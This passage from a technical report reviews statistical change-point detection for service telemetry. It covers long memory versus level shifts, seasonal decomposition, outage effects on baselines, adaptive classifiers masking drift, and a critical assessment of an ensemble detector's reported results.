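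The test extends to several shifts. If M_n is too large, the analyst splits the part with the larger CUSUM value at its most likely change-point, then compares the largest of the three resulting CUSUM values with a slightly higher critical value, about 1.54 at the 5 percent level. The analyst repeats this up to a maximum number of shifts. If the statistic is still too large, the analyst concludes that some stretch of the record has long memory.

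The analyst has to choose the maximum number of shifts in advance, and Berkes and colleagues suggest looking at a plot to do so. They have in mind two or three shifts in ten years of daily stock-index returns. A telemetry series could have dozens, and if the analyst allows enough shifts, the procedure can classify almost any record as short memory.

Berkes and colleagues ran the one-shift test on 1,000 simulated series of 2,021 points, about a week of five-minute data. At the 5 percent level, the test wrongly reported long memory in 6.5 percent of the series with a shift, an acceptable rate. But it detected long memory in only 20 percent of the series that had it (d = 0.35). They explain that these series often contain a calm period and a volatile one, which the test's first step separates, so each part looks less persistent than the whole.

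They applied the test to the squared daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1992 to 1999, for which they estimated H = 0.84. The test statistic, M_n = 1.34, was just below the 10 percent critical value, so the test did not reject the hypothesis of a single shift. In simulations at the 10 percent level, the test found long memory in only 32.5 percent of the long-memory series, so the result is weak evidence for a shift.

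### More power, and protection against outliers

Much of the weakness comes from the Bartlett estimate. In *Robust Discrimination between Long-Range Dependence and a Change in Mean*, Gerstenberger (2018) replaced it with an estimate from the sums of non-overlapping blocks. This raised the detection rate from 27 to 68 percent on 2,000 points of fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.9. It also raised the rate of false reports of long memory from 2.5 to 6.0 percent for a shift of size 1 in the middle of the record. With the new estimate, the false-report rate was 9.5 percent when the shift came a quarter of the way through.

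These results may overstate how well the test works. The formula for the block length assumes first-order autoregressive noise, and all the short-memory series in the simulations were of that type, with λ = 0.4. Telemetry with more complicated short-memory noise could produce more false reports of long memory. The test also often misses weak long memory, detecting it only 27 percent of the time at H = 0.6. With 500 points, or 42 hours of data, the detection rate is only 32 percent even at H = 0.9.

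Gerstenberger's main contribution is a version that uses the Wilcoxon rank statistic both to find the split and to test the two parts. Gerstenberger compared it with the CUSUM version after multiplying four points in each series by 50. At H = 0.9 and 2,000 points, these outliers inflated the CUSUM version's variance estimate, which lowered its detection rate from 68 to 47 percent. The rank version's rate stayed at 64 percent, which makes it the safer choice for latency data.

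Baek and Pipiras (2012), in *Statistical tests for a single change in mean against long-range dependence*, took another approach. Characiejus, Kokoszka and Meng (2024), in *Estimation of the long-run variance of nonlinear time series*, describe it and extend its theory to many nonlinear short-memory series. They repeat Baek and Pipiras's criticism that the test of Berkes and colleagues can have low power. The alternative is to subtract the mean of each part, estimate H from the residuals with the local Whittle method, and compute:

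T = 2√m (Ĥ − 1/2)

Here m is the number of low frequencies used in the estimate. T is approximately standard normal if the residuals have short memory, so a value above 1.645 indicates long memory at the 5 percent level.

The result depends heavily on m, the number of lowest frequencies used. With Wenger's bandwidth (m = 141 for a week), the test detects long memory when the estimate of H exceeds 0.57, but short-memory noise can exceed that too. For an autoregressive series with λ = 0.74, the estimate would be about 0.65, and the test would nearly always detect long memory where there is none. Reducing m to 45 lowers the estimate to about 0.52 and mostly avoids this error. However, it also raises the threshold to 0.62, so the test would usually miss a true H of 0.6.

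Baek and Pipiras (2014), in *On distinguishing multiple changes in mean and long-range dependence*, extended the method to several shifts. They found that the volatility of financial series looked more like shifts in the mean, while telecommunication and river data looked more like long memory. This supports the view that network traffic has long memory, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of AI services, whose load depends on different users and a few very large customers.

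All these tests treat shifts as the null hypothesis, so they tend not to reject shifts when the record is short. Qu (2011) made true long memory the null hypothesis instead. *A multivariate test against spurious long memory* extends that test to several series. An operator could run both kinds of test on the same record. If neither rejects its null hypothesis, the record is too short to tell shifts from long memory.

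### How a shift can hide itself

The redesigned change-point tests need an estimate of H to set their thresholds. Rooch, Zelo and Fried (2016), in *Estimation methods for the LRD parameter under a change in the mean*, point out that this is circular. A shift raises the estimate of H, the higher estimate raises the threshold, and the test may then miss the shift.

In their simulations of 1,000 points with H = 0.7, a shift of one standard deviation at the midpoint raised the local Whittle estimate of H by about 0.11. That increase would raise the threshold of a CUSUM test scaled by n^H by about 60 percent.

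One remedy is to remove the most likely shift before estimating H. Another is to ignore the lowest frequencies, which shifts affect most. Rooch and colleagues' main proposal is to estimate H in a short window around each point and average the results. A single shift then affects only the few windows that contain it. The table gives the root mean squared error in H for series of 1,000 points, based on 1,000 simulations each.

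| Series | Whole record | Shift removed first | Lowest frequencies ignored | Overlapping windows of about 31 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 0.7, no shift | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| H = 0.7, one shift of 1σ | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| H = 0.7, one shift of 2σ | 0.219 | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| H = 0.7, three shifts of 2σ | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.189 | 0.034 |
| H = 0.7 with extra short-range correlation, no shift | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.103 | 0.215 |
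| H = 0.5 with extra short-range correlation, no shift | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.091 | 0.263 |

The short windows work very well on pure fractional Gaussian noise, even with three large shifts. They fail in the last two rows, where the noise also has a moving-average component that correlates neighbouring points. A window of 31 points covers about two and a half hours, which is too short to distinguish correlation that fades within minutes from correlation that lasts for days. The series in the last row has no long memory, but the method would typically estimate H at about 0.76.

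Telemetry probably has both short-range and long-range correlation, so the short windows are risky. Rooch and colleagues recommend more than 100 points per window and a procedure that first estimates and removes the short-range part. Removing one shift from the whole record worked best on the series with short-range correlation, but it performed badly when there were three shifts. Rooch and colleagues warn against repeating the removal, because it takes out too much of the real structure and makes H much too low.

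On real data, the choice of method can affect the estimate of H more than sampling error does. For yearly minimum levels of the Nile from 773 to 1281, Rooch and colleagues estimated H at 0.97 from the whole record, 0.93 after removing a shift, and 0.78 from short windows with the correction. They suspect the record contains a level shift, but the true H is unknown.

### Real changes that nobody needs to act on

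If a service's slow fluctuations are in fact frequent small level shifts, many alarms that look false under a long-memory model are correct. The mean did change, perhaps because a customer moved a batch job or a popular application updated its prompts, but the engineer on call still has nothing to repair.

Better statistics can't remove these alarms, because they come from treating every change-point as an incident. If each of 1,000 series changes level once a week on average, even a perfect detector would page the team in the earlier example about 143 times a day, when it could tolerate two.

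Standard deviations are a poor guide to what counts as an incident, especially on a large service. In the earlier example of bursty but independent arrivals, a shift of one standard deviation is only 1.2 percent of traffic. A CUSUM detects it within an hour, but few operators would want to be woken for it. They could instead define an incident by its consequences, such as a 10 percent loss of traffic or a doubling of failed requests, and then convert that threshold to standard deviations for each series.

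The operator can build this minimum into the CUSUM through v, the amount it subtracts at each check. Suppose only shifts of at least three standard deviations matter, so the operator sets v = 1.5 and keeps the threshold at h = 5. If the series moves between the baseline and a level one standard deviation higher, the sum still falls by 0.5 per check on average at the higher level. The textbook CUSUM falls at the same rate when there is no change, so ordinary level changes rarely trigger an alarm. A fault that raises the series three standard deviations above the baseline triggers one after about four checks, or 20 minutes.

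The same settings also work reasonably well if the noise has long memory. At H = 0.8, under Norros's approximation, the sum exceeds the threshold 0.7 percent of the time when nothing has changed, the same as for the textbook settings on independent noise. An operator who needs to detect only large faults may therefore not have to know which explanation is right. Very strong persistence remains a problem, because at H = 0.95 the sum exceeds the threshold about 15 percent of the time when nothing has changed.

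### Long memory as a useful description

Diebold and Inoue caution against dismissing long memory as an illusion. They argue that when shifts are rare, structural change and long memory are "effectively different labels for the same phenomenon", and a long-memory model may still predict well. They cite a study by Clements and Krolzig in which simple autoregressions often forecast better than switching models, even when the data came from a switching model. Berkes and colleagues also accept that a long-memory model can describe a long and possibly changing series compactly.

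H can be useful for monitoring even if the series doesn't truly have long memory. If H = 0.8 describes a series well, the daily mean differs from its long-run value by more than half a standard deviation on about one day in eight. An operator who knows this won't treat such a day as an incident, whether the cause is persistent noise or a customer's changing habits. A short-memory model fitted to the same data would give such days a probability of almost zero.

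The case is weaker when the operator needs to find small faults quickly. At H = 0.8, a CUSUM with a long-memory threshold can take about three days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If the data are actually independent noise with a few level shifts, the textbook CUSUM detects a shift of that size in less than an hour, provided someone resets its baseline after each shift. For short-term forecasts, which a monitor that checks every five minutes mostly depends on, Berkes and colleagues suggest fitting a short-memory model to the data since the last estimated change-point.

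If the training record for a long-memory model contains several long outages, they raise the estimate of H and the thresholds based on it, so the next outage of the same kind may look normal. Operators should therefore exclude known incidents from the record before they estimate H.

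## Removing trend and season before testing

The 1.5σ sine wave in Artemov and Burnaev's simulations triggers the textbook CUSUM every day because a busy afternoon looks like an upward shift. The load is more than 0.5σ above its daily mean for over nine hours a day. Over those hours the sum climbs to about 73, against a threshold of 5, and stays above the threshold for more than 13 hours. The second sum, which detects downward shifts, does the same half a day later, so at least one of the two is always in alarm, even without noise.

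A threshold above 73 would stop these alarms, but it could also miss a fault that raises the load by 3σ for an hour, which adds only about 30 to the sum. Operators therefore have to subtract the cycle, though not perfectly. Without noise, a leftover wave can't make the sum climb if its amplitude is below 0.5σ, and it needs an amplitude of about 0.63σ to reach the original threshold. Noise lowers the practical limit. At the crest of a 0.4σ wave, the sum falls by only 0.1 per check on average instead of 0.5, so a short run of high values can trigger an alarm.

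### Moving averages

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is the simplest baseline that follows the load:

m_t = (1 − α)m_{t−1} + αx_t

The residual is x_t − m_{t−1}, the new point minus the exponentially weighted average of the earlier points. The average lags behind the cycle, and a larger α shortens the lag. Reducing the 1.5σ sine wave to 0.2σ in the residual requires an α of about 0.16, which makes the average depend mostly on the last half hour.

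A lasting shift then disappears from the residuals just as quickly, with half of it gone after 20 minutes and nearly 90 percent after an hour. A shift of one standard deviation adds only about 1.1 to the CUSUM before it fades. To reach the threshold of 5, a shift must be about two standard deviations, unless noise also raises the sum.

A Shewhart chart suits these residuals better, because the first residual after a shift still contains the whole shift. Münz (2010), in *Traffic Anomaly Detection and Cause Identification Using Flow-Level Measurements*, compared several combinations on data from an internet provider and found that exponential smoothing with a Shewhart chart detected certain kinds of relevant anomalies without much tuning. This combination still can't detect a small lasting shift.

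### Seasonal profiles

A seasonal profile avoids this fading by using earlier weeks to predict the current one. Classical decomposition first estimates the trend with a one-week moving average and subtracts it. It then builds the profile by averaging the detrended values for each time of the week, so all Mondays at 10:00 share one value. Subtracting the profile as well leaves the remainder.

Seasonal-trend decomposition (STL) replaces the averages with local regressions that give nearby points more weight than distant ones. Its robust version also gives less weight to outliers. STL lets the profile change slowly from week to week, which suits quasi-seasonal telemetry.

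Testing the remainder can miss a lasting shift, because the trend follows the shift and subtracting the trend may remove it. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht therefore subtract only the seasonal part and test the sum of trend and remainder. They monitored how often the rules of a hospital's alert system fired each day. Their method fits STL to the last 140 days and looks for a shift in the last 14. It compares the likelihood of the data under one mean with that under two, using Student's t-distribution so that outliers have less influence.

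They tested it on 14 rules with 22 known changes. Its average delay across all false-positive rates was 0.32 days, compared with 0.62 for the best existing method and 1.88 for random scores. When they artificially doubled the counts, its average delay was 0.39 days, compared with 1.19 for the best alternative. For a 20 percent increase, its average delay was 1.72 days, little better than 2.01 for random scores.

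The existing methods apparently ran on counts that still contained the weekly cycle, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of STL from that of the t-distribution. The averages also include false-positive rates too high for on-call use. The experiment supports keeping the trend in the tested series, but it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get.

### Singular spectrum analysis

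Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) estimates the shape of the cycle from the data. It cuts the series into overlapping stretches and finds the few shapes that account for most of their variance (two are enough for a pure sine wave). The analyst treats the leading shapes as trend and season, and the rest as residual. Artemov and Burnaev used the size of the residual as a test statistic.

Long memory causes trouble here because slow noise also has a large variance over several hours, so some of it can end up among the leading shapes with the cycle. Artemov and Burnaev add that retraining the decomposition live on many series requires a lot of computation.

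### A filter built for long-memory noise

Artemov and Burnaev designed their own filter around an explicit model of the noise. It works as follows:

1. Take all points in a time window and fit a cubic polynomial to them, assuming H = 0.5.
2. Subtract the cubic, estimate σ from the residuals, and estimate H from the standardised residuals. The estimate uses detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how fluctuations grow with the length of the stretch.
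3. Fit the cubic again with the estimated H, and recalculate σ.
4. Slide the window along the series and repeat. Each point lies in many windows, and the average of their refitted cubics at that point is the trend estimate.

The two-step idea dates back at least to Yajima (1988), whose *On Estimation of a Regression Model with Long-Memory Stationary Errors* studied the large-sample behaviour of fitting a regression by least squares and then estimating the memory from the residuals. Dahlhaus (1995), in *Efficient Location and Regression Estimation for Long-Range Dependent Regression-Models*, constructed weights for polynomial trends that are fully efficient in large samples even though H is estimated.

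Artemov and Burnaev ask only for a "sufficiently large" window, but the daily cycle limits it to about a day. A least-squares cubic fitted to one full day of the sine wave misses it by 0.1σ to 0.3σ, depending on where the window starts. Fitted to two days, it leaves at least 70 percent of the wave's variance in the residuals. Real load curves with sharper morning rises need a shorter window.

The averaging in step 4 also works best on past data. A point from yesterday lies in windows that extend to both sides of it, but the newest point lies only at the end of the latest window. For independent noise, the standard error of a cubic fit is 2.7 times as large at the end of a window as in the middle, so a live monitor has to work with a less accurate value.

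### The data and the trend errors

The artificial series last one week, with 2,016 points at five-minute intervals. Each is the sine wave, with a period of 288 points, plus fractional Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and H = 0.95. One transient change begins at a random time between the end of the first day and the end of the sixth, and lasts 5 to 100 points. Its size is 5σ in the easy set and 3σ in the hard one. Artemov and Burnaev generated 1,000 series for training and 1,000 for testing.

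These series are hard because of their noise. Their daily cycle is a sine wave that repeats exactly, with no weekend effect or drift, so they don't test whether a method can follow a quasi-seasonal trend.

Two real data sets have such trends. The Abilene data contain 132 series of traffic between pairs of nodes in a research network at 12 places in the United States, from March to September 2004. The Yandex data are counts of requests to a mapping system. The daily curve of these requests differs between weekdays and weekends and changes over the year. Both data sets use five-minute intervals. Nobody knows the true trend in real traffic, so Artemov and Burnaev could only show examples of the fitted curves. Their filter gave a smooth curve, while the EWMA followed the data more closely, including the anomalies.

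For the easy artificial set, they report these errors:

| Method | Error in the trend | Error in forecasting the next point |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA | 7.84% | 7.34% |
| SSA | 8.96% | 5.65% |
| SSA with an extra week of history | 5.58% | 3.80% |
| Artemov and Burnaev's filter | 5.72% | 3.06% |

The filter's trend error is 27 percent lower than the EWMA's. SSA does slightly better with an extra week of data, but the filter still forecasts more accurately. Without standard errors, the difference between 5.58 and 5.72 percent means little.

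The percentages can't come from the series exactly as described. The printed formula divides each error by the true value, and a sine wave passes through zero twice a day. The errors in the forecasting column are also too small. Even a forecaster who knew the trend and H exactly would miss the next point by about 0.47σ, because that much of the noise is unpredictable. For this to be 3.06 percent of the load, the load would have to be at least 15σ, but the sine wave only runs from −1.5σ to 1.5σ. Artemov and Burnaev probably added a constant base load.

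The ranking of the methods can still be right, but with a base load of 15σ, a trend error of 5.72 percent is nearly 0.9σ, and it grows with the base load. An error of this size is plausible because at H = 0.95 the noise moves the daily mean by 0.75σ. A curve flexible enough to follow the daily cycle will also follow that movement, so the fitted trend includes the slow part of the noise as well as the real trend.

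### Does the correction for H help?

Artemov and Burnaev's table includes no version of the filter without steps 2 and 3, so it can't show how much the correction contributes. As other evidence, they use a million simulations to plot how the trend error depends on the H used in the fit, but they rescaled the errors to run from 0 to 1, so the plot doesn't show the size of the gain. They also give an example in which the corrected curve follows the true trend much better than the uncorrected one.

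That example has a true H of 0.1, which is the opposite of long-range dependence. Neighbouring points have a correlation of −0.43, and trends are easier to estimate in such noise. Beran and Feng proved that local polynomial fits converge faster when H is below 0.5 than when the noise is independent.

The correction also matters far more there. Ginovyan (2026), in *Asymptotic behavior of the variance of BLUE for the mean*, surveys results on how much an analyst loses by using a plain average instead of the best weighted average. Applied to fractional Gaussian noise, his formula for large samples gives:

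| H | Variance of the best weighted average, relative to the plain average |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 0.95 | 99% |

Knowing H would therefore reduce the variance of an estimated level by 44 percent in the example, but by only 1 percent on the simulated telemetry. For the slope of a straight line, a similar calculation gives a variance reduction of about 10 percent at H = 0.95, which lowers the standard error by only 5 percent. If the uncorrected fit is ordinary least squares, most of the filter's advantage over the EWMA probably comes from the cubic and the overlapping windows.

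The theory behind the filter also assumes a different kind of noise from that in the telemetry model. Artemov and Burnaev (2017), in *Optimal estimation of a signal perturbed by a fractional Brownian noise*, derived the best fit for a signal plus fractional Brownian motion with a known H. The variance of fractional Brownian motion grows over time, whereas the noise in the telemetry model has a constant mean and variance.

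For a straight line, the difference is easy to see. The theory estimates the slope as a weighted average of the steps between neighbouring points, and a step at time s in a window of length T gets a weight proportional to:

[s(T − s)]^(1/2 − H)

At H = 0.5, all steps have equal weight, so the intermediate points cancel and the slope depends only on the first and last points. If the noise is independent from point to point, the standard error of this slope over a day of data is about seven times that of least squares. For fractional Gaussian noise, the exponent should be 3/2 − H. With H = 0.95, the formula above gives the most weight to the steps at the two ends of the window, although the best fit gives those steps the least.

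Artemov and Burnaev refer to this formula in their 2016 algorithm but describe the noise as fractional Gaussian, and they don't explain how they adapted the weights. Their good results suggest that the program differs from the printed formula. Either way, the proof of optimality doesn't apply to the telemetry model, so the evidence for the filter comes from the simulation.

### What remains in the residuals, and what disappears

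Subtracting a weekly seasonal profile leaves the long memory in place because the slow noise doesn't repeat every week. Krämer and Sibbertsen proved their divergence results for the residuals of regression models, so fitting known explanatory variables first does not make the standard CUSUM valid.

Noise also introduces errors into the profile. At H = 0.95, a profile averaged over four weeks has an error of roughly 0.37σ at each time of the week, even after the analyst removes each week's overall level. Much of this error comes from slow noise, so it can last for hours, and it recurs at the same time every week until the analyst updates the profile.

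Fitting a trend in a one-day window removes fluctuations slower than a day but leaves faster ones. If the analyst subtracts each day's mean from noise with H = 0.95, neighbouring points still have a correlation of about 0.7, and points an hour apart about 0.2, so they violate the textbook CUSUM's assumption of independence.

Real changes disappear along with the slow noise. A cubic can reproduce any straight line exactly, so if a service's latency rises steadily over two weeks, the fit absorbs the whole rise and the residuals show nothing. Transient changes lose part of their size, depending on how long they last. For a least-squares cubic in a one-day window centred on the change, the share absorbed at the midpoint of the change is:

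| Duration of the change | Share absorbed by the trend |
|---|---|
| 5 points (25 minutes) | 4% |
| 50 points (4 hours 10 minutes) | 38% |
| 100 points (8 hours 20 minutes) | 73% |

A 3σ shift that lasts 100 points would appear as only 0.8σ in its middle. The fitted curve also rises before the shift begins and stays high after it ends, which creates false dips on both sides.

An operator can avoid this by subtracting only the season and estimating it from earlier weeks. If the baseline for each time of the week is the median of the previous five weeks, a lasting shift stays visible at full size for three weeks before the baseline moves to the new level. However, all the slow noise also stays in the series, and the operator has to set thresholds that allow for it. No smoother can remove slow noise without risking the removal of slow degradation too, because the two can look identical in a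 single series. To tell them apart, the operator needs other information, such as a second series that is affected by the same users but not by the fault.

### Outages that come back every week

An outage can distort the seasonal profile long after engineers have repaired the fault. In *Handling Seasonal Data with Outliers*, Lebedevich (2014) took 35 days of Wikipedia page views, set two hours of them to zero, and ran a classical decomposition. The simulated outage distorted both the trend and the seasonal pattern, and a false outlier appeared in the remainder component every week.

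The moving average removes a total of one week from the ends of the five-week record, so each value in the profile is a mean of four. An outage 10σ deep therefore lowers the profile for those two hours by 2.5σ, and normal traffic in the other weeks appears as a false outlier, 2.5σ too high. The textbook CUSUM would raise an alarm after three checks, at the same hour every week.

Holt-Winters smoothing, which extends the EWMA with a trend and a seasonal profile, has a similar problem. It gives the most weight to recent weeks, so after an outage or a public holiday it forecasts another dip a week later, as Lebedevich points out. With a seasonal smoothing weight of 0.3, a 10σ outage creates a false excess of 3σ the following week and 2.1σ the week after.

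Medians largely prevent outliers from distorting the estimates, because one bad week out of five barely moves them. Münz also found robust estimates useful for reducing the bias from outliers in the training data. Lebedevich found that medians gave a much cleaner decomposition, but that a median filter leaves abrupt steps in the trend. An analyst who tests only the remainder may therefore miss a real step. He advises removing only the season when looking for steps, as Liu and colleagues do.

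Even a robust estimate such as the median will include a fault in the seasonal profile if the fault recurs at the same time in most weeks, perhaps because a nightly batch job exhausts the servers. Operators should exclude known incidents when estimating the profile, as they should when estimating H, and check the profile for unexplained dips.

### When the monitored system adapts

A detector can lose the signal when its baseline adapts or when the monitored system itself adapts. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied a CUSUM that monitors the errors of an adaptive random forest, a classifier made of ten decision trees that update with every labelled example. When a tree's errors rise, the forest replaces it with a newly trained one.

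After a sudden change in the data, the error rate jumps and the CUSUM starts to climb, but the forest is meanwhile learning the new pattern. If its errors return to normal before the CUSUM reaches the threshold, the monitor raises no alarm. With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM detected none of the jumps in the error rate below 11 percentage points, 92 percent of those of about 33 points, and only 4 percent of those of 50 points.

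Beyond a certain size, larger changes are harder to detect because the forest adapts to them faster. The average peak of the sum rose from about 5 for the smallest jumps to about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, then fell to 19 for the largest. An EWMA baseline absorbs every shift at the same rate whatever its size, so a larger shift always adds more to the sum.

Minato and colleagues also switched off parts of the adaptation to find out which part erases the signal. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6 percent of the erased errors, and the first tree replacement for 0.7 percent. Replacing trees still reduced detection. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 33 points, the CUSUM detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace them freely.

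At a lower threshold of 8, the CUSUM reliably detected jumps above 15 points, but it raised far too many false alarms when the classifier already made some errors before the change. On one real benchmark stream with a single true change, a CUSUM-type monitor raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and 7 with a single tree that didn't adapt. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to unnecessary tree replacements, since each new tree makes more errors until it has learned enough.

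These experiments cover sudden changes and tree-based classifiers, with each correct label arriving before the next prediction. Neural networks may adapt at a different speed, but the mechanism depends only on whether the system recovers faster than the sum can rise.

A forest that kept learning but never replaced its trees would still hide about half the changes in that test. Minato and colleagues therefore tried a forest without internal change detectors. The monitor then missed none of the large changes, but after the most severe one this forest was about 24 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive forest. Freezing a telemetry baseline while engineers investigate a suspected fault does much less harm, because the baseline affects only the monitor, not the service.

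## Combining weak detectors into an ensemble

A trend filter leaves correlated noise in the residuals, and the size and duration of the next fault are unknown. Textbook detectors require the noise correlation and the fault's size and duration as inputs. Artemov and Burnaev (2015), in *Ensembles of detectors for online detection of transient changes*, therefore proposed running several simple detectors, called weak detectors, on the same series and combining them into an ensemble with weights learned from past faults. In their 2016 study, they applied this approach to the residuals of their long-memory filter.

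### Five detectors, one likelihood ratio

The 2016 ensemble contains a CUSUM, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector, a posterior-probability detector, a Shewhart chart and a fifth member that the paper calls only "the changepoint detector". The Shewhart chart uses the latest residual alone. The CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and posterior-probability detectors use the likelihood ratio Λ(θ), which is the probability density of all observations since time θ if a shift began then, divided by their density if nothing changed. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, write these three in a common form:

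- The CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest Λ(θ) over all possible starting times.
- Shiryaev–Roberts is the logarithm of the sum of Λ(θ) over all starting times.
- Posterior probability is the logarithm of a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prior probability p that a fault begins at any given check.

The three are more alike than their names suggest. Noonan (2021), in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, gives the first two as recursions, where r is the likelihood ratio of the newest observation alone:

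CUSUM: V_t = max(1, V_{t−1}) · r

Shiryaev–Roberts: R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · r

Noonan reports that each of the two detectors does better than the other on its own measure of delay when the shift is tiny, but that the difference shrinks for a shift of one standard deviation. The posterior-probability detector adds even less to the ensemble. If the operator expects one fault a week (p = 1/2,016), its weights for faults that began within the last day differ by at most 15 percent, so apart from a constant it is nearly the same as the Shiryaev–Roberts detector.

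### How the ensemble learns its weights

Artemov and Burnaev divide each detector's statistic by that detector's own threshold. A scaled value s of 1 therefore means that the detector would raise an alarm by itself. Logistic regression then turns the scaled values into a number between 0 and 1:

a_t = 1 / (1 + exp(λ_0 − Σ λ_kj s_k(t−j)))

The sum runs over the detectors k and the latest p + 1 values of each, indexed by j from 0 to p. The ensemble raises an alarm when a_t reaches a threshold h_A.

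Suppose an ensemble has two detectors, each with weight 4, and that λ_0 = 6 and h_A = 0.5. If both detectors are at 0.8, a_t is 0.60 and the ensemble raises an alarm, although neither detector would alone. If one is at 1.1 and the other at 0.2, a_t is only 0.31 and the ensemble raises no alarm, although the first detector would alone.

To choose the weights, the training procedure minimises a loss averaged over labelled weeks:

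F = c_∞ × (share of normal time spent in alarm) + c_0 × (share of fault time spent without an alarm)

The constants c_∞ and c_0 are the penalties for the two errors. This loss is hard to minimise directly because a small change in a weight usually moves no point across the threshold, so the loss stays the same and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. Artemov and Burnaev therefore replace the yes-or-no test of whether a_t exceeds h_A with a logistic function of a_t − h_A, which changes a little whenever a_t does.

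With h_A = 0.5, the smooth replacement gives a normal point a loss that rises almost linearly, from 0.38 when a_t = 0 to only 0.62 when a_t = 1. Training therefore pushes a_t down during normal operation and up during faults, but gives no extra weight to points near the threshold, where small changes in a_t determine whether an alarm sounds.

The costs matter more than the smoothing. A week with a 50-point fault has 39 normal points for every faulty one. If c_∞ = c_0, eight hours of false alarm add as much to the loss as missing 12 minutes of the fault. An operator who considers an hour of false alarm as bad as an hour of undetected fault would need c_∞ to be 39 times c_0, or about 2,000 times if such a fault occurs once a year. Artemov and Burnaev don't state which costs they used. Their loss also counts time rather than alarms, so one eight-hour false alarm adds as much as 96 separate five-minute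 ones, which would be much worse for the engineer on call.

### What the experiment found

Artemov and Burnaev compared the ensemble with three other kinds of detector on the simulated weeks described in the previous section. The first counts how many recent EWMA residuals exceed a limit. The second runs a CUSUM on EWMA residuals, with its assumed shift tuned on the training weeks. The third is SSA, tested both with and without an extra week of history.

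They used two measures. The first is the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how precision (the share of detections that are real) trades off against recall (the share of faults detected) as the threshold varies. The second is a plot of the share of normal time in alarm against the share of fault time without an alarm.

| Data | Area under the precision–recall curve | Time in error |
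|---|---|---|
| Easy (5σ) | Tuned CUSUM slightly ahead of the ensemble, which beat the rest | Ensemble best |
| Hard (3σ) | SSA with an extra week best; ensemble best among methods given equal data | Ensemble best |

The paper shows these results as curves, without numerical areas or standard errors. It concludes that the ensemble "significantly outperforms the rival algorithms" on precision and recall, but on each data set another method had a larger area. The extra week makes the comparison with SSA unequal, but the handicap is artificial because most operators have far more than one week of history.

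The rule for counting detections also complicates the ranking. A detection is an unbroken stretch above the threshold, and it counts as correct if any part of it overlaps the fault. A monitor in alarm all week would therefore produce one correct detection and score 100 percent on both precision and recall. Artemov and Burnaev point out that the SSA statistic stays high for longer than the ensemble's in their example, so the rule may have inflated SSA's score. The ensemble did best on the time-based measure, which doesn't have this flaw.

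Even so, the experiment can't show that the improvement came from combining detectors. The ensemble ran on residuals from the new filter, while the CUSUM ran on EWMA residuals. To separate the two effects, Artemov and Burnaev would have needed to run a tuned CUSUM on the new filter's residuals as well.

For the real Abilene and Yandex series, the paper plots the ensemble's output around a few short changes. It does not count missed faults or false alarms, so its conclusion that the method is effective on real data is based on these examples.

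### Precision when every week has a fault

Every simulated week contains exactly one fault, lasting a little over four hours on average. Few real series fail that often, and precision depends heavily on how often they do. If a detector finds a share r of faults, raises f false alarms a week, and faults occur π times a week, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f)

In the test π = 1. The table shows what happens to precision when the detector stays the same and faults become rarer.

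| Precision with one fault a week | One fault in 4 weeks | One fault in 10 weeks | One fault a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 29% | 7% |
| 90% | 69% | 47% | 15% |
| 99% | 96% | 91% | 66% |

If a detector with 90 percent precision in the test ran on a series that fails once a year, about 85 percent of its alarms would be false. It would raise the same number of false alarms as in the test, but there would be fewer real faults to detect.

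The more useful figure for an operator is f. At 80 percent recall, a test precision of 90 percent means 0.09 false alarms per series per week, or about 13 a day across 1,000 series. To stay within the earlier budget of two a day, the detector would need a precision of 98.3 percent in a test like this one. On a precision–recall curve, the whole range that matters to such an operator lies in a narrow band at the top.

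### The missing baseline

A simple calculation, new to this report, suggests that the simulated faults are easier to detect than Artemov and Burnaev claim. They call the faults "remarkably hard to detect" because of the trend and the long-memory noise. At H = 0.95, however, neighbouring points of the noise have a correlation of 0.87, so the noise changes little from one check to the next. The difference between neighbouring points has variance 4 − 2^(2H), in units of σ², which gives a standard deviation of 0.52σ. In the differenced series, a jump of 3σ is therefore 5.8 standard deviations, and a jump of 5σ is 9.7.

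The daily cycle hardly matters either. The sine wave never changes by more than 0.033σ in five minutes, so the operator doesn't need to remove it.

A Shewhart chart of the differences, with limits at 4.5 times their standard deviation, would meet the earlier budget of two false alarms a day across 1,000 series. It would still detect about 90 percent of the hard faults at their first point, and its precision on the simulated test would be above 98 percent.

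The result depends strongly on H:

| H | Standard deviation of the differences | Size of a 3σ jump, in those standard deviations | 3σ jumps detected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41σ | 2.1 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.98σ | 3.0 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.72σ | 4.2 | 37% |
| 0.95 | 0.52σ | 5.8 | 90% |

Very long memory makes a sudden jump easier to detect but a change in the average harder. With H = 0.95, averaging over a 50-point fault reduces the noise only from 1σ to 0.82σ, so a 3σ shift in the average is just 3.6 standard deviations of the averaged noise. CUSUM and related detectors get their power from accumulating observations, which helps little here.

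This may also explain why the tuned CUSUM did so well on the easy data. An EWMA that puts nearly all its weight on the latest point produces residuals close to simple differences. The paper doesn't give the weight, so this is a guess.

Differencing misses the same 3σ shift if it builds up over half an hour, because each step is then only about one standard deviation of the differences. If independent noise, such as the randomness of individual requests, makes up a tenth of the variance, the jump shrinks from 5.8 to 4.5 standard deviations and the chart catches only half the faults. The chart also marks only the beginning and end of a fault, so it would need an extra rule to stay in alarm between them and do well on the time-based measure.

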